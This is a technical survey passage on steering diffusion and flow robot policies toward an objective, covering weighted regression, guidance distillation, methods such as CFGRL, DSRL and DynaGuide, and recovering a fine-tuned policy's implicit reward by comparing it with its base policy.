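For a large dataset from N(0,1) with weights exp(2a), the average weight is e² and the average squared weight is e⁸. The effective fraction of the dataset is therefore e⁴/e⁸ = e⁻⁴, or about 1.8%, so 1,000 weighted actions are worth about 18 unweighted ones. The weighted mean is still 2, the correct value, but a small number of actions determine it. The largest of 1,000 draws from N(0,1) is usually around 3.2. The target policy takes larger actions than that about 11% of the time, and the network has to extrapolate to produce them.

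In this example, a tilt that moves the mean by m leaves an effective fraction of exp(−m²). That fraction is 37% at m = 1 and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ at m = 6, which corresponds to β = 1/3.

The problem gets worse with more dimensions. A chunk of five actions with seven numbers each has 35 coordinates. Moving each coordinate by half a standard deviation leaves an effective fraction of exp(−35/4), or about 0.016%, of the data, so 10,000 chunks would count as fewer than two. The critic's gradient avoids this problem because it gives a direction for improving a chunk even when the data contains no better one. That may be one reason weighted regression did so badly against DPPO on the two-armed Transport task.

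In *FLOWRL*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they compared online methods. As the number of action dimensions grew, SDAC, a weighted method, fell further behind a standard Gaussian algorithm, while two methods that use the critic's gradient stayed competitive.

Exponential weights also magnify the critic's mistakes. If the critic overrates an action by 3 and β = 1, that action gets 20 times too much weight. Peng and colleagues capped the weights to stop such actions from causing enormous gradients. In the running example, a cap of 20 raises the effective sample size from 18 to about 290, but it also changes the policy's training target. Every action above 1.5 gets the same weight, and the policy's mean falls from 2 to about 1.26.

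Tagle, Ruiz-del-Solar and Tobar (2025), in *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared exponential weights with bounded ones on the D4RL running tasks. Bounded weights scored 75.5 on average, while two exponential versions scored 69.9 and 63.6. They suspect that exponential weights make training unstable. Their network learns to generate the weights along with the actions instead of using them in the loss, so the result is only indirect evidence about weighted training.

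### Small steps with fresh samples

A large tilt can be split into several small ones. Suppose the engineer draws 1,000 actions from N(0,1), weights them by exp(a/2) and trains a new policy, which should be N(0.5,1). The effective fraction is exp(−1/4), so the weighted sample is equivalent to about 780 unweighted actions. Three more rounds, each with 1,000 new actions from the latest policy, lead to N(2,1). The four rounds use 4,000 actions in total, while a single round would take about 42,500 to get 780 effective actions.

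The new samples are essential because weighting the original 1,000 actions by exp(a/2) four times is the same as weighting them once by exp(2a), which gives an effective sample size of 18.

The procedure has two drawbacks. First, small steps add up, as they do in DPPO, and it has no stopping rule. After eight rounds the policy is N(4,1), which is 8 nats from the original base policy. With a fixed critic, the number of rounds acts like a temperature. Second, the critic has to rate the new actions, which is risky offline. Weighting only dataset actions avoids this second problem.

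Most of the recent methods differ in which actions they weight:

| Method | Actions it weights | Policy it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage-weighted regression | actions stored from earlier policies | mixture of those policies, tilted |
| QIPO | actions from the dataset | base policy, tilted |
| DPMD | actions from the previous version of the policy | previous version, tilted |
| QVPO | a mix of random actions and the policy's own | exp(Q/β), no base policy |
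| SDAC | clean actions that could lie behind a noisy one | exp(Q/β), no base policy |

Zhang and colleagues' QIPO alternates between training the critic and training the flow by weighted regression, according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*. DPMD uses the small-step method.

In the online running tasks that Gao and colleagues tested, SDAC and DPMD did best overall, although the Gaussian baseline remained competitive on most tasks. QVPO was unstable. All three weighted methods trained slowly because they generate and score many actions for each update. SDAC made 256 updates per second, QVPO 151 and DPMD 126, compared with 676 for Q-score matching.

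QIPO, which trains the objective into the weights, averages 86.0 in its published scores on the nine D4RL running tasks. The exact guidance of Lu and colleagues, which keeps the objective outside the weights, averages 86.6. The comparison is rough because the experiments weren't run side by side, but the theory predicts similar scores. DAC has no guarantee of exactness, yet it averaged 93.9 when Gao and colleagues ran it, so exactness evidently doesn't decide the ranking on these tasks.

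### Guidance distillation in image models

Weighted training is inefficient when good actions are rare in the data, but a guided policy already produces them. If the guidance in the running example is exact, 1,000 guided samples come from N(2,1), and a network can imitate them with equal weights, so all 1,000 contribute fully to training.

Distilling guidance comes from image generation, where it was meant to speed up sampling. Ho and Salimans's classifier-free guidance evaluates the network twice at every denoising step, once with the label and once without. *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (2022) trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the guided model's output. The student takes the guidance weight, from 0 to 4, as an input, so the user can still adjust it. A simpler design that kept separate predictions with and without the label produced visible artifacts when the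 student used few steps.

*One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023) uses a fixed guidance strength instead. Its training set pairs each starting noise sample with the image the guided model makes from it. The student learns to go from the noise to the image in one step, and a second loss pulls the distribution of its images toward the guided model's.

*Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that earlier methods for a widely used image model either gave the student the guidance scale as an input or dropped the setting. It instead distills at a scale of 1 and lets the user apply any scale when sampling, partly because the paths from noise to image get more complicated at high scales and are harder for the student to copy. *Consistent Distribution Matching for Data-Free Diffusion Distillation* (2026) still trains its student toward a guided target,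 so the student absorbs part of the guidance signal during training.

### ReGuide: guide, collect, retrain, repeat

In robotics, guidance changes which states the robot reaches as well as what it does in them. *ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) makes use of this. Policies trained on few demonstrations tend to drift into states that no demonstrator visited, where they make further mistakes. A guided run that recovers from such a drift is a demonstration of how to recover, but earlier guidance methods discarded it.

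ReGuide works as follows:

1. Lin and colleagues train a base policy by imitation, on 10 to 80 demonstrations depending on the task.
2. They run it many times and use the successes and failures to train a dynamics model. Given the current situation and an action chunk, this network predicts where the robot will end up.
3. They group the states in the demonstrations into phases, such as reaching and inserting, and choose representative states in each phase as targets.
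4. During a new run, each of the later denoising steps estimates the finished action chunk, and the dynamics model predicts its outcome. If the outcome is moderately far from the current phase's targets, guidance moves the estimate in the direction that brings the outcome closer.
5. They keep the successful runs, add them to the training data and train the policy on the result with the ordinary denoising loss.
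6. The new policy generates the next batch of guided runs.

The guide measures distance from demonstrated states and contains no reward, so the only information about the task's outcome comes from the yes-or-no check in step 5. That check is the simplest form of weighted training, giving each successful run a weight of 1 and each failed run a weight of 0.

Step 4 leaves the action unchanged if the predicted outcome is already close to the targets, since a correction could spoil a good action. It does the same if the outcome is very far from them, where the dynamics model is unreliable. Most of the gain on Transport came from this upper limit. Guidance raised success by 4.4 percentage points with both limits and by 1.4 with only the lower one. Applying the gradient to the estimated clean action instead of the noisy one also helped a little (51.4% against 48.9%), probably because the dynamics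 model had only seen clean actions. Critics have the same weakness at noisy actions.

The tests used four Robomimic tasks, including Tool Hang, in which the robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. Each figure is the percentage of 2,500 simulated attempts that succeeded.

| Training | Can | Square | Transport | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 49 | 56 | 47 | 3 |
| Base policy with guidance | 50 | 58 | 51 | 4 |
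| Fine-tuned, one round | 60 | 66 | 65 | 16 |
| Fine-tuned, two rounds | 62 | 71 | 69 | 24 |
| Retrained from scratch | 68 | 71 | 68 | 17 |
| Retrained from scratch, then fine-tuned | 72 | 73 | 71 | 23 |

Guidance alone added between 1 and 5 points, while retraining policies on the guided runs added at least 10 in the first round. Just copying the guided policy couldn't produce the larger gain, so it must come largely from keeping the successful runs and adding data from states the policy reaches.

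A control experiment supports this reading. When Lin and colleagues retrained on the same number of runs collected without guidance, success on Transport rose from 47% to 59%, compared with 68% after retraining on guided runs. Success rose to 58% on Can and 65% on Square, compared with 68% and 71% with guided runs. Retraining on unguided runs therefore produced roughly half of the gain.

The gains are probably somewhat overstated. For each task, the table shows the best of several dataset sizes, chosen by the same kind of test that produced the reported numbers, and the results fluctuate from one size to the next. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the retrained Square policy, which started at 71%, two of the three sizes lowered it to about 66% and the third raised it to 73%. Each result comes from a single trained policy, and the experiments include no real robot. They did not update the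 dynamics model between rounds, which they think may explain why later rounds need more data.

Filtering by success, like exponential weighting, can require many samples. On Tool Hang, the guided base policy succeeds in 3.8% of attempts, so collecting the 20 successful runs used in the first round takes about 520 attempts. After that round, the policy succeeds 16% of the time even without guidance, so 20 successes take about 125 attempts. Small steps with fresh samples help for the same reason they do with exponential weights.

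### What the distilled policy keeps

The distilled policy learns the guide's corrections from the actions in its training data and can reproduce them in situations similar to those in that data.

Distillation fixes the guidance strength. In the running example, a policy distilled at w = 1 always samples from N(2,1). Applying the same guidance to the distilled policy shifts the distribution again, to N(4,1), and another round of distillation would train that second shift into the weights. ReGuide limits this build-up by guiding only when the robot has drifted. A distilled image model that takes the guidance weight as an input avoids the problem because it learned a range of strengths. CFGRL, a reinforcement-learning method based on classifier-free guidance, also keeps the strength adjustable.

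The objective is fixed as well. Changing ReGuide's targets affects only new guided runs until the policy trains on them.

Weighted training and distillation also inherit errors from the guide, but not always the same ones. If the critic's slope is 3 instead of 2, both methods produce N(3,1). If the critic is right but the guidance is approximated, only distillation is affected. A student that imitates actions from the constant push, which overshoots, learns roughly N(4,1). Weighted training uses no guidance during denoising, so its target is still N(2,1). ReGuide's success check removes guide errors that make the task fail but keeps those that don't, such as a needlessly rough movement that usually works.

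The distilled policy also lacks the guide's measure of how far the predicted outcome is from the demonstrations. While ReGuide's guide is running, an operator could read this distance, and the guide stops intervening when the distance is too large for its predictions to be reliable. The distilled policy produces an action in every state, without predicting the outcome or applying a distance limit.

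## Methods that keep the strength or choice of objective adjustable

Distilling a policy at one guidance weight fixes both the objective and its strength. Other methods also use a learned value or outcome model, but they let the operator change either a number or a whole component after training.

| Design | Base policy | What training adds | What an operator can change without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
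| Label as an extra input | the same network with the label left blank | a response to the label | how strongly the label acts |
| Critic picks among samples | unchanged | a critic | the number of samples, or the whole critic if another exists |
| Small corrective network | unchanged | the correction | whether the correction runs |
| Network that chooses the starting noise | unchanged | the noise network | whether the noise network runs |
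| Guidance by a dynamics model | unchanged | a model of what actions lead to | the goals and the guidance weight |

### One network, with and without a label

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, turned classifier-free guidance into a reinforcement-learning method called CFGRL. It can work with a critic or without one. In the version with a critic, each action in the dataset gets an optimality label:

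o = 1 if A(s,a) ≥ 0, otherwise o = 0

A flow policy learns to imitate the data with this label as an extra input. The label is blank in 10% of the training examples, so the same network also learns to imitate the data as a whole. All actions count equally in the loss, so a few actions cannot dominate a batch as they can in weighted regression.

To act, the sampler runs the network both ways at every step and combines the two velocities:

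v = (1 − w) · v(x, blank) + w · v(x, o = 1)

At w = 0 the result is the base policy, and at w = 1 it is a policy that imitates only the actions labeled good. Above 1, the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two. (Ho and Salimans start counting at the labeled model, so their weight is one lower for the same policy.)

In the running example, suppose the network generates N(0,1) without the label and N(2,1) with it. The two velocities then differ by the same correction that QAM learns in this example, and multiplying that correction by w gives N(2w,1), as with exact guidance. One trained network can therefore produce N(1,1) at w = 0.5, N(2,1) at w = 1 and N(6,1) at w = 3. The dataset has almost no actions around 6, so it is easy to set w too high.

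### Why the guided policy should improve on the base

Frans and colleagues prove an improvement for any policy of the form

π(a|s) ∝ base(a|s) · f(A(s,a))

where f is never negative and never decreases as the advantage grows. The reward-tilted policy is the case f = exp(A/β).

The proof starts by drawing two actions, a and a′, independently from the base policy. Whichever has the higher Q-value also has a value of f at least as high, so

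(Q(a) − Q(a′)) · (f(a) − f(a′)) ≥ 0

Averaging over both draws gives E[Q·f] ≥ E[Q] · E[f], and dividing by E[f] gives

E[Q·f] / E[f] ≥ E[Q] = V(s)

The left side is the average Q-value of the new policy's actions. So in every state, taking one action from the new policy and then following the base policy is at least as good as following the base policy throughout. By the policy improvement theorem, using the new policy at every step is also at least as good as using the base policy.

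The same argument applies when f is raised to any power w ≥ 0, which gives the policy that guidance with weight w is meant to sample. But it compares each of these policies only with the base, so it doesn't guarantee that w = 3 beats w = 1. It also assumes exact advantages and exact sampling.

### A setting that should do nothing

With a yes/no label, f is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a positive power does not change it. Frans and colleagues point out that, in theory, every w above zero should therefore give the same policy. In their experiments, however, performance usually rose with w, although on some tasks it fell again at high values, probably because the policy had moved too far from the data.

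The weight probably works because the sampler applies guidance to noisy actions, where it isn't exact. In the running example, the label is 1 for every action above 0. A finished action is on one side of 0 or the other, but an action at x = 0 halfway through denoising, where α = σ, could end up on either side. The exact guidance term there is about 0.8. At w = 3 the sampler applies 2.4, which pushes the action further right than the theoretical policy would. The improvement theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the setting that operators would use. Frans and colleagues note that a more graded label would make the theoretical policy depend on w properly.

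### Results, including the losses

Frans and colleagues compared CFGRL with other ways of turning a critic into a policy on eight Robomimic datasets and nine OGBench tasks. All methods used the same critic. The table gives a selection of the success rates, in percent, averaged over four seeds.

| Task | Weighted regression (diffusion) | Flow Q-Learning | CFGRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, skilled demonstrators | 15.6 | 4.4 | 50.0 |
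| Square, mixed demonstrators | 3.3 | 1.1 | 16.7 |
| Can, mixed demonstrators | 64.4 | 41.1 | 77.8 |
| Transport, skilled demonstrators | 5.6 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Ant soccer | 14.2 | 31.7 | 41.7 |
| Large point maze | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.0 |
| Ant maze with teleporters | 5.0 | 37.5 | 19.2 |
| Single cube | 40.0 | 56.7 | 45.8 |

CFGRL was best or tied for best on all eight Robomimic datasets. On OGBench it lost on four of the nine tasks: the three at the bottom of the table and a 3×3 puzzle on which every method scored below 6%. The results vary a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 43 points for CFGRL on the large point maze.

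The comparison probably understates Flow Q-Learning's performance. In Park and colleagues' experiments, it scored 97 on the single cube and 76 on a task with several objects, but it scored 0 on the latter task here. The shared critic learned only from actions in the dataset, whereas Flow Q-Learning normally also trains its critic on its own policy's actions. The table therefore compares ways of using a given critic more than it compares the complete methods.

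Frans and colleagues tried five guidance weights per task for CFGRL using one trained network, whereas the other methods needed a new training run for each setting. Choosing among the weights still requires trying them on the task itself, which isn't possible in a purely offline setting.

### Goals as the label

The version of CFGRL without a critic builds on goal-conditioned imitation, in which the network receives a future state from the same demonstration as its goal and learns which actions led there. The learned policy equals the base policy multiplied by the probability that an action leads to the goal, so it has the form f(A) that the proof requires. Ordinary goal-conditioned imitation is the case w = 1, and guidance allows larger weights.

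With w fixed at 3, success rose from 4% to 30% in the giant point maze and from 13% to 37% on a cube task with camera input. It fell from 46% to 41% in the point maze with teleporters and stayed at 0% on the 4×4 puzzle. All of these experiments were in simulation.

Here an operator can change both the strength and the goal, since the goal is an input to the network. The operator can choose only the kinds of goals the network was trained on, which are states the robot should reach, and can't use that input to request a gentler movement toward the same state.

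### A text label in a large robot model

π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses nearly the same design on real robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the model reads the label as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", before it generates its actions.

A separate value network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The reward is −1 per step, with a large penalty for failure, so faster success scores higher. An action gets the positive label if its estimated advantage exceeds a task-dependent threshold. Corrections by a human operator always get the positive label, assuming that experts correct well. After collecting new attempts on the robot, Amin and colleagues retrain the value network and then the policy. Each round starts from the pretrained model, which they found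 helps avoid drift.

Amin and colleagues randomly omit the label during training, so the operator could apply a guidance weight above 1 at run time. They don't use such weights by default because high weights can push actions to the edges of their range and make the robot aggressive, and have no effect on the parts of the model that generate text. Instead, they control the strength through the threshold for labeling actions. In the running example, labeling every action that has a positive advantage gives a policy with a mean of 0.8, while labeling only the top 10% gives a mean of about 1.75. Changing the threshold requires retraining.

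Leaving out the label makes the model imitate everything it was trained on, including attempts by earlier versions of itself, so it doesn't restore the original imitation policy.

Adding experience from the robot more than doubled successful tasks per hour for espresso making and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. On a T-shirt task with a strict standard, the earlier policy often folded the shirt wrongly, and two rounds of 600 attempts raised success to 97%. Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same data with weighted regression and a variant of DPPO. Both completed far fewer folds per hour, and the policies trained with weighted regression were noticeably slower. The π∗0.6 experiments address one gap in the evidence for CFGRL, which Frans and colleagues had tested only in simulation. However, they mostly test the label and the training loop, and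 they give little evidence about adjusting the weight on a real robot.

### Picking the best of several samples

The simplest way to keep the objective separate is to leave the denoising steps unchanged. *IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) trains a diffusion policy by imitation and a critic separately, using only actions from the dataset. When the robot acts, the policy generates several candidate actions, and the critic's scores determine which one the robot executes. The critic doesn't need to have a usable gradient, and it never scores a noisy action.

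The number of candidates controls the strength of the objective, as the guidance weight does in guided sampling. In the running example, the best of 10 draws from N(0,1) averages about 1.5. Matching the reward-tilted policy's average of 2 takes about 27 draws, and reaching 3 takes more than 400. An operator can replace the critic between actions if a critic for the new objective exists.

But the method can only choose among actions the base policy generates. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) collects published scores for ten OGBench tasks. IDQL succeeded 96% of the time with a single cube and 0% of the time in the large ant maze. Its average score across the ten tasks was about 17, against about 39 for Flow Q-Learning.

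### Small corrections on top

Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Decorator*, keep the base policy frozen and train a small network whose output is added to each action:

executed action = base action + correction

Reinforcement learning trains only the correction, using a signal for task success. The base policy can be a black box. In the experiments, it was either a diffusion policy or a transformer that chooses among clusters of actions.

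Unrestricted corrections fail on precise tasks. One task requires inserting a peg with 3 millimeters of clearance, so a randomly initialized network almost never succeeds and gets no reward to learn from. Yuan and colleagues limit each coordinate of the correction to between −α and α, and apply the correction with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The method reached near-perfect success on most of the eight simulated tasks, and the robot kept the imitation policy's smooth movements.

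The limit also bounds the damage a wrong objective can do in a single action. With α = 0.5 in the running example, the best correction is +0.5 and the policy becomes N(0.5,1), however steeply the critic rises. If the objective's sign turns out to be wrong, this policy scores −1 on the true objective, compared with −4 for a policy fine-tuned to N(2,1). Switching the correction off restores the base policy exactly. However, many small corrections in the same direction can still take a robot somewhere its demonstrators never went.

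### Choosing the starting noise

In a flow policy, or a diffusion policy sampled without fresh noise, the starting noise z fully determines the action. In diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), Wagenmaker and colleagues freeze the policy and train a small network to choose z instead of drawing it at random. The frozen policy becomes part of the small network's environment, so almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the network.

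Their main version trains three networks:

1. An action critic learns the value of finished actions from experience.
2. A noise critic learns to predict, for random z, the action critic's score for the action that z produces.
3. A noise policy learns to choose the z that the noise critic rates highest.

The second step saves a lot of trial and error because many z values lead to nearly the same action. Once the action critic has learned that action's value, the noise critic can learn the value of every z that leads to it, including ones the robot has never tried. On the Square task, the version without the action critic needed about twice as many samples.

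DSRL doesn't backpropagate through the denoising steps or need access to the policy's weights, so a company could let customers adapt a robot model without releasing it. On a real arm, a policy that put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 attempts succeeded in 9 of 10 after about 40 practice episodes. Wagenmaker and colleagues also used DSRL to steer π₀, an earlier Physical Intelligence model with 3.3 billion parameters. Its success at turning on a toaster rose from 5 of 20 attempts to 18, and at putting a spoon on a plate from 15 to 19. On the ten OGBench tasks above, DSRL averaged about 38, roughly the same as Flow Q-Learning, which trains a new policy.

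Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that DSRL stays close to the data because the frozen base policy, by construction, turns any noise into an action like those it was trained on. This holds only if the noise network chooses values that random draws would plausibly produce. In the running example, the base flow maps every starting number to itself, so z = 6 produces the action 6, far outside the data. Wagenmaker and colleagues also acknowledge that the base policy determines what DSRL can explore, and that nothing guarantees every policy can be steered. DSRL learned more slowly when inexperienced operators had supplied the demonstrations.

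Later work has changed how the frozen policy's input noise is chosen. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) replaces the noise network with a single fixed noise vector, used in every situation. It argues that DSRL fails when applied directly to the large action chunks of robot foundation models, and that the usual remedy, repeating the same noise throughout the chunk, departs from the noise the model trained on. *OGPO* (2026) tests a version of DSRL that draws several noise vectors from the noise network and uses the critic to pick one, combining DSRL with the selection method from IDQL. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) applies DSRL to robots that move among people.

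DSRL has no setting for strength, but an operator can remove the noise network and go back to random noise, or train a new one for a different objective without changing the large model.

### Steering toward pictures of an outcome

Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, keep the whole objective outside the policy. They train a dynamics model to predict what the scene will look like after an action chunk, expressed as features from a pretrained vision network. The operator supplies pictures of outcomes the robot should bring about and, optionally, of outcomes it should avoid. The guidance objective is

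d = log Σ exp(−distance²/c) over wanted outcomes − the same sum over unwanted ones

where each distance is between the predicted outcome and a picture, and c is a constant. Each denoising step follows the gradient of d through the dynamics model. ReGuide also steers with a dynamics model, but it retrains the policy on the guided runs, whereas DynaGuide leaves the policy as it was. Du and Song trained their dynamics model on noisy actions so that its gradients would be usable early in denoising.

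In a simulated room with drawers, switches and a cabinet, DynaGuide produced the requested behavior 70% of the time, 8.7 times as often as the unguided policy. A policy trained to take a goal picture as input was nearly perfect when the pictures matched the situation. When Du and Song randomized irrelevant details, such as the robot's position, that policy fell below 10% on average, and guidance with the dynamics model did 5.4 times as well. An external objective therefore works better for requests nobody planned for, although a trained-in goal input works better on the goals it was trained for.

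Du and Song also used the same dynamics model to pick among samples, as IDQL does with a critic. Picking among samples worked less well when the wanted behavior was rare. DynaGuide still got the robot to flip a switch 40% of the time when the base policy's data kept only 1% of the original demonstrations of that behavior. On a real arm, it made an existing cup-handling policy choose the requested color in 72.5% of attempts. It also doubled how often the robot touched a computer mouse, which the policy had never trained on, though the robot still touched cups more often.

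Stronger guidance can make the movements incoherent. Repeating each denoising step several times helps but requires more computation. Du and Song also note that pictures specify an outcome but not how the robot gets there.

### What a change of strength can't do

Suppose actions have two independent coordinates, a₁ and a₂, each distributed as N(0,1) under the base policy. If CFGRL is trained on Q = 2a₁, then at weight w the first coordinate follows N(2w,1) and the second remains N(0,1). Lowering w to 0 stops the robot from pursuing a₁, but 2a₂ averages 0 at every weight, so an operator who later wants to increase 2a₂ needs new labels and more training.

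A sign error is a special case because a negative weight can reverse an objective the network has learned, at least in theory. In the one-dimensional example, w = −1 gives N(−2,1), which is exactly the tilted policy for −2a. But the improvement proof doesn't cover negative weights, and reversing the label in a real robot model would steer it toward slow or failed attempts, because those actions received the negative label.

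IDQL can switch to the 2a₂ objective without changing the policy. With the new formula as its critic and 27 candidate actions, it selects actions whose second coordinate averages about 2, starting with the next action. If the new objective is available only through experience and not as a formula, someone has to train a critic first. Policy Decorator and DSRL each need a new small network, and the operator can run the base policy until it is ready. DynaGuide needs only new images, as long as they show the desired change and the dynamics model can predict it.

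## Reading the objective back from a fine-tuned policy

In the running example, an operator can read the objective 2a directly while it is in a separate critic. Once fine-tuning has changed the base policy from N(0,1) to N(2,1), anyone who has only the two policies has to infer the objective from them.

### Subtracting the base policy

If both policies are available, the calculation is short. The score of N(2,1) is −a + 2 and the score of N(0,1) is −a. The difference is 2, and a function with slope 2 everywhere is 2a plus a constant. This works for any reward-tilted policy, because

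log π*(a|s) − log base(a|s) = Q(s,a)/β − log Z(s)

and taking the gradient with respect to the action removes Z(s).

Nuti and colleagues turned this idea into a method. Their relative reward is the function that, used as guidance, would turn one diffusion model (the base) into another (the expert). They compare two denoising processes that start from the same noise and receive the same fresh noise at every step, but have different drifts (the non-random part of each step). They prove that exactly one correction makes the first process follow the second along its whole path, and not just match its finished action, and that this correction is the difference between the two drifts.

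The proof compares the corrected process with the expert's. If they follow the same path, subtracting one from the other cancels the noise, so the accumulated difference between their drifts must be zero at every moment. The drifts therefore agree along the path, and because the noise can carry a path anywhere, they agree everywhere.

The drifts of two diffusion models with the same noise schedule differ only in their scores, so the correction is the difference between the scores, up to a known factor. In the running example, this difference is 2α at each noise level, which is the exact guidance term.

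For a flow policy, multiplying the difference in velocities by t/(1−t) gives the difference in scores. QAM's correction in the running example then becomes 2t/((1−t)² + t²), which reaches 2 at t = 1. However, the factor t/(1−t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. At t = 0.99 the two velocities differ by only about 0.02 and the factor is 99, so a network error of 0.02 would become as large as the objective itself. Reading the objective a little earlier in the flow reduces this problem but blurs the result.

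### When the difference isn't a gradient

The difference between two true scores is always a gradient because each score is itself a gradient, but a network's output isn't guaranteed to be a gradient, since it is just one number per action coordinate.

Suppose an action has two coordinates and the learned scores differ by (2 − 0.3a₂, 0.3a₁). The 2 comes from the objective 2a₁, and the rest is a small rotation caused by approximation error. Integrating this difference once around a circle of radius 1 gives about 1.9, whereas the gradient of any reward function would give 0 because the path ends where it began. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, point out that such a field implies cyclic preferences, in which one action beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

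Nuti and colleagues therefore project the difference onto the closest gradient field, measured by squared distance. In the example, the swirl is orthogonal to every gradient over a disk centered on the origin, so the projection there leaves (2, 0), which integrates to 2a₁. They prove that the projection is unique if the squared difference has a finite integral over all of space. Even the running example fails that condition, because a constant 2α has an infinite one. The training loss avoids the issue by averaging over noisy data:

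E ‖∇ρ(x,k) − (s₂(x,k) − s₁(x,k))‖²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores from the base and expert models at noise level k, and ρ is a new network that outputs a single number. The loss trains the gradient of ρ to match the difference between the two scores, so each update needs second derivatives. The loss does not constrain ρ where there is no data, so ρ may be inaccurate there.

The method doesn't need a simulator or the original dataset, since both models can generate the noisy samples. In the maze experiments, training ρ took about 2 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 24 hours for each diffusion model.

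Ji and colleagues avoid the projection by changing the policy. Their network, EnergyFlow, outputs a single number, the energy, for each state and action. It denoises by following the energy's gradient, so its denoising field can't contain a swirl. The restriction didn't hurt imitation on five Robomimic tasks, where EnergyFlow averaged 93.8% success against 91.2% for an ordinary diffusion policy.

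### Mazes, running robots and pictures

The decision-making models in Nuti and colleagues' experiments generate whole plans, like Diffuser, so the relative reward scores trajectories that include states. In four simulated mazes, the base model learned from trajectories with random starts and goals, and each expert from trajectories that all led to one goal. Eight goals per maze and five random seeds gave 160 extracted rewards.

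In 125 of the 160 cases (78%), the highest point on the reward map was within one grid cell of the true goal. A simple classifier that saw only the extracted reward distinguished expert trajectories from base ones with an average accuracy of 84% (range 65% to 97%). New agents trained from scratch on the extracted rewards collected about 74% as much true reward as agents trained on the real one. These are good results, but the method still misplaced the goal in about a fifth of the cases, even though the objective was easy to recover because the map was flat with a single goal and both the base and expert models were available.

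On the D4RL running tasks, the base model learned from low-scoring data and the expert model from expert data. The experiment tested whether guiding the base model with the extracted reward would improve it. The comparison was a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart.

| Task | Base | Base guided by the classifier | Base guided by the relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 30.4 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
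| Hopper | 24.7 | 25.1 | 27.0 |
| Walker2d | 28.2 | 28.0 | 38.4 |

According to the theorem, exact guidance would have turned the base model into the expert, which scores about 100. Guidance with the extracted function raised the base model's average from 27.8 to 32.4, only a small part of the difference. The same function also raised the average of a better model, which was not used in the extraction, from 71.4 to 78.8.

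The last experiment compared the image generator Stable Diffusion with Safe Stable Diffusion, a version meant to avoid inappropriate pictures. The extracted reward separated the two models' outputs with over 90% accuracy. High-scoring images were harmless, while low-scoring ones typically contained violent, hateful or otherwise disturbing material. But the two models have identical weights, and the safe version changes only the sampler, which steers away from undesirable prompts. In this case, the method recovered an objective outside the weights from its effects.

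### A reward for every difference

None of these experts came from reinforcement learning. In the mazes and running tasks, the expert differed from the base because it imitated different data. Apparently no one has published a test on a diffusion policy fine-tuned with reinforcement learning toward a known reward. Such a test would be fairly easy to run with QAM, because its base network and critic are both available for comparison.

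The closest evidence comes from language models. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior, to models fine-tuned with human feedback. The recovered rewards approximated the original objectives and often worked as well or better for reducing toxic output. The paper also reports that results depended on model size and that several rewards could fit the same model.

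An auditor should be cautious, because the method found rewards even in the maze experiments, where the expert wasn't trained with a reward. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) proves that every fine-tuned classifier corresponds to exactly one implicit reward, log(tuned/base), however it was trained. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) considers the reward that would turn one company's language model, Gemma 2 2B, into another's, Llama 3.2 3B, though neither was fine-tuned from the other. For flow models, *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) derives the reward equivalent to its own objective, which trains toward a new dataset. That reward depends on the unknown density of the data, so it can't be computed directly.

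A relative reward therefore describes the difference between two models, including any side effects of training. Suppose fine-tuning on Q = 2a moves the policy's mean to 2 but also halves its standard deviation, giving N(2, 0.25). The score difference is then 8 − 3a, and the relative reward is 8a − 1.5a² plus a constant. This peaks at about a = 2.7, so an auditor would conclude that the objective penalizes actions larger than that, although the true objective keeps increasing with a.

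Because of the drift that Yang and colleagues found, the network's noise predictions may also stop matching the policy's score after policy-gradient training. The theorem still gives a correction that turns one denoising process into the other, but that correction may not be the gradient of log(tuned/base).

### The temperature

Even with perfect networks, subtraction gives Q/β, not Q itself. Objectives of 2a with β = 1 and 20a with β = 10 lead to the same policy, N(2,1). If the developer recorded β, multiplying by it restores the scale. In TRQAM, the weight λ plays the role of β and changes during training, so an auditor would need the training log.

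Policy gradients without a KL penalty, as in DPPO, have no β, and a steeper objective only moves the policy faster. In the running example, training on 2a and training on 20a for a tenth as long both end at N(2,1). The relative reward is 2a in both cases, so it measures how far training moved the policy, not how steep the objective was.

### A constant for each state

Taking the gradient with respect to the action also removes any term that depends only on the state. If the critic computes 2a + 100 in one state and 2a − 100 in another, the tilted policy is N(2,1) in both, and its difference from the base is the same. An auditor can tell that the critic rates larger actions higher in each state, but not that it rates the first state far above the second.

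The full log ratio doesn't recover the difference between the states either. In the example it equals 2a − 2 in both, because log Z(s) cancels the 100 or −100. Ji and colleagues state the general result for policies without a base. The energy ranks the actions within a state exactly, but comparisons between states contain an unknown term.

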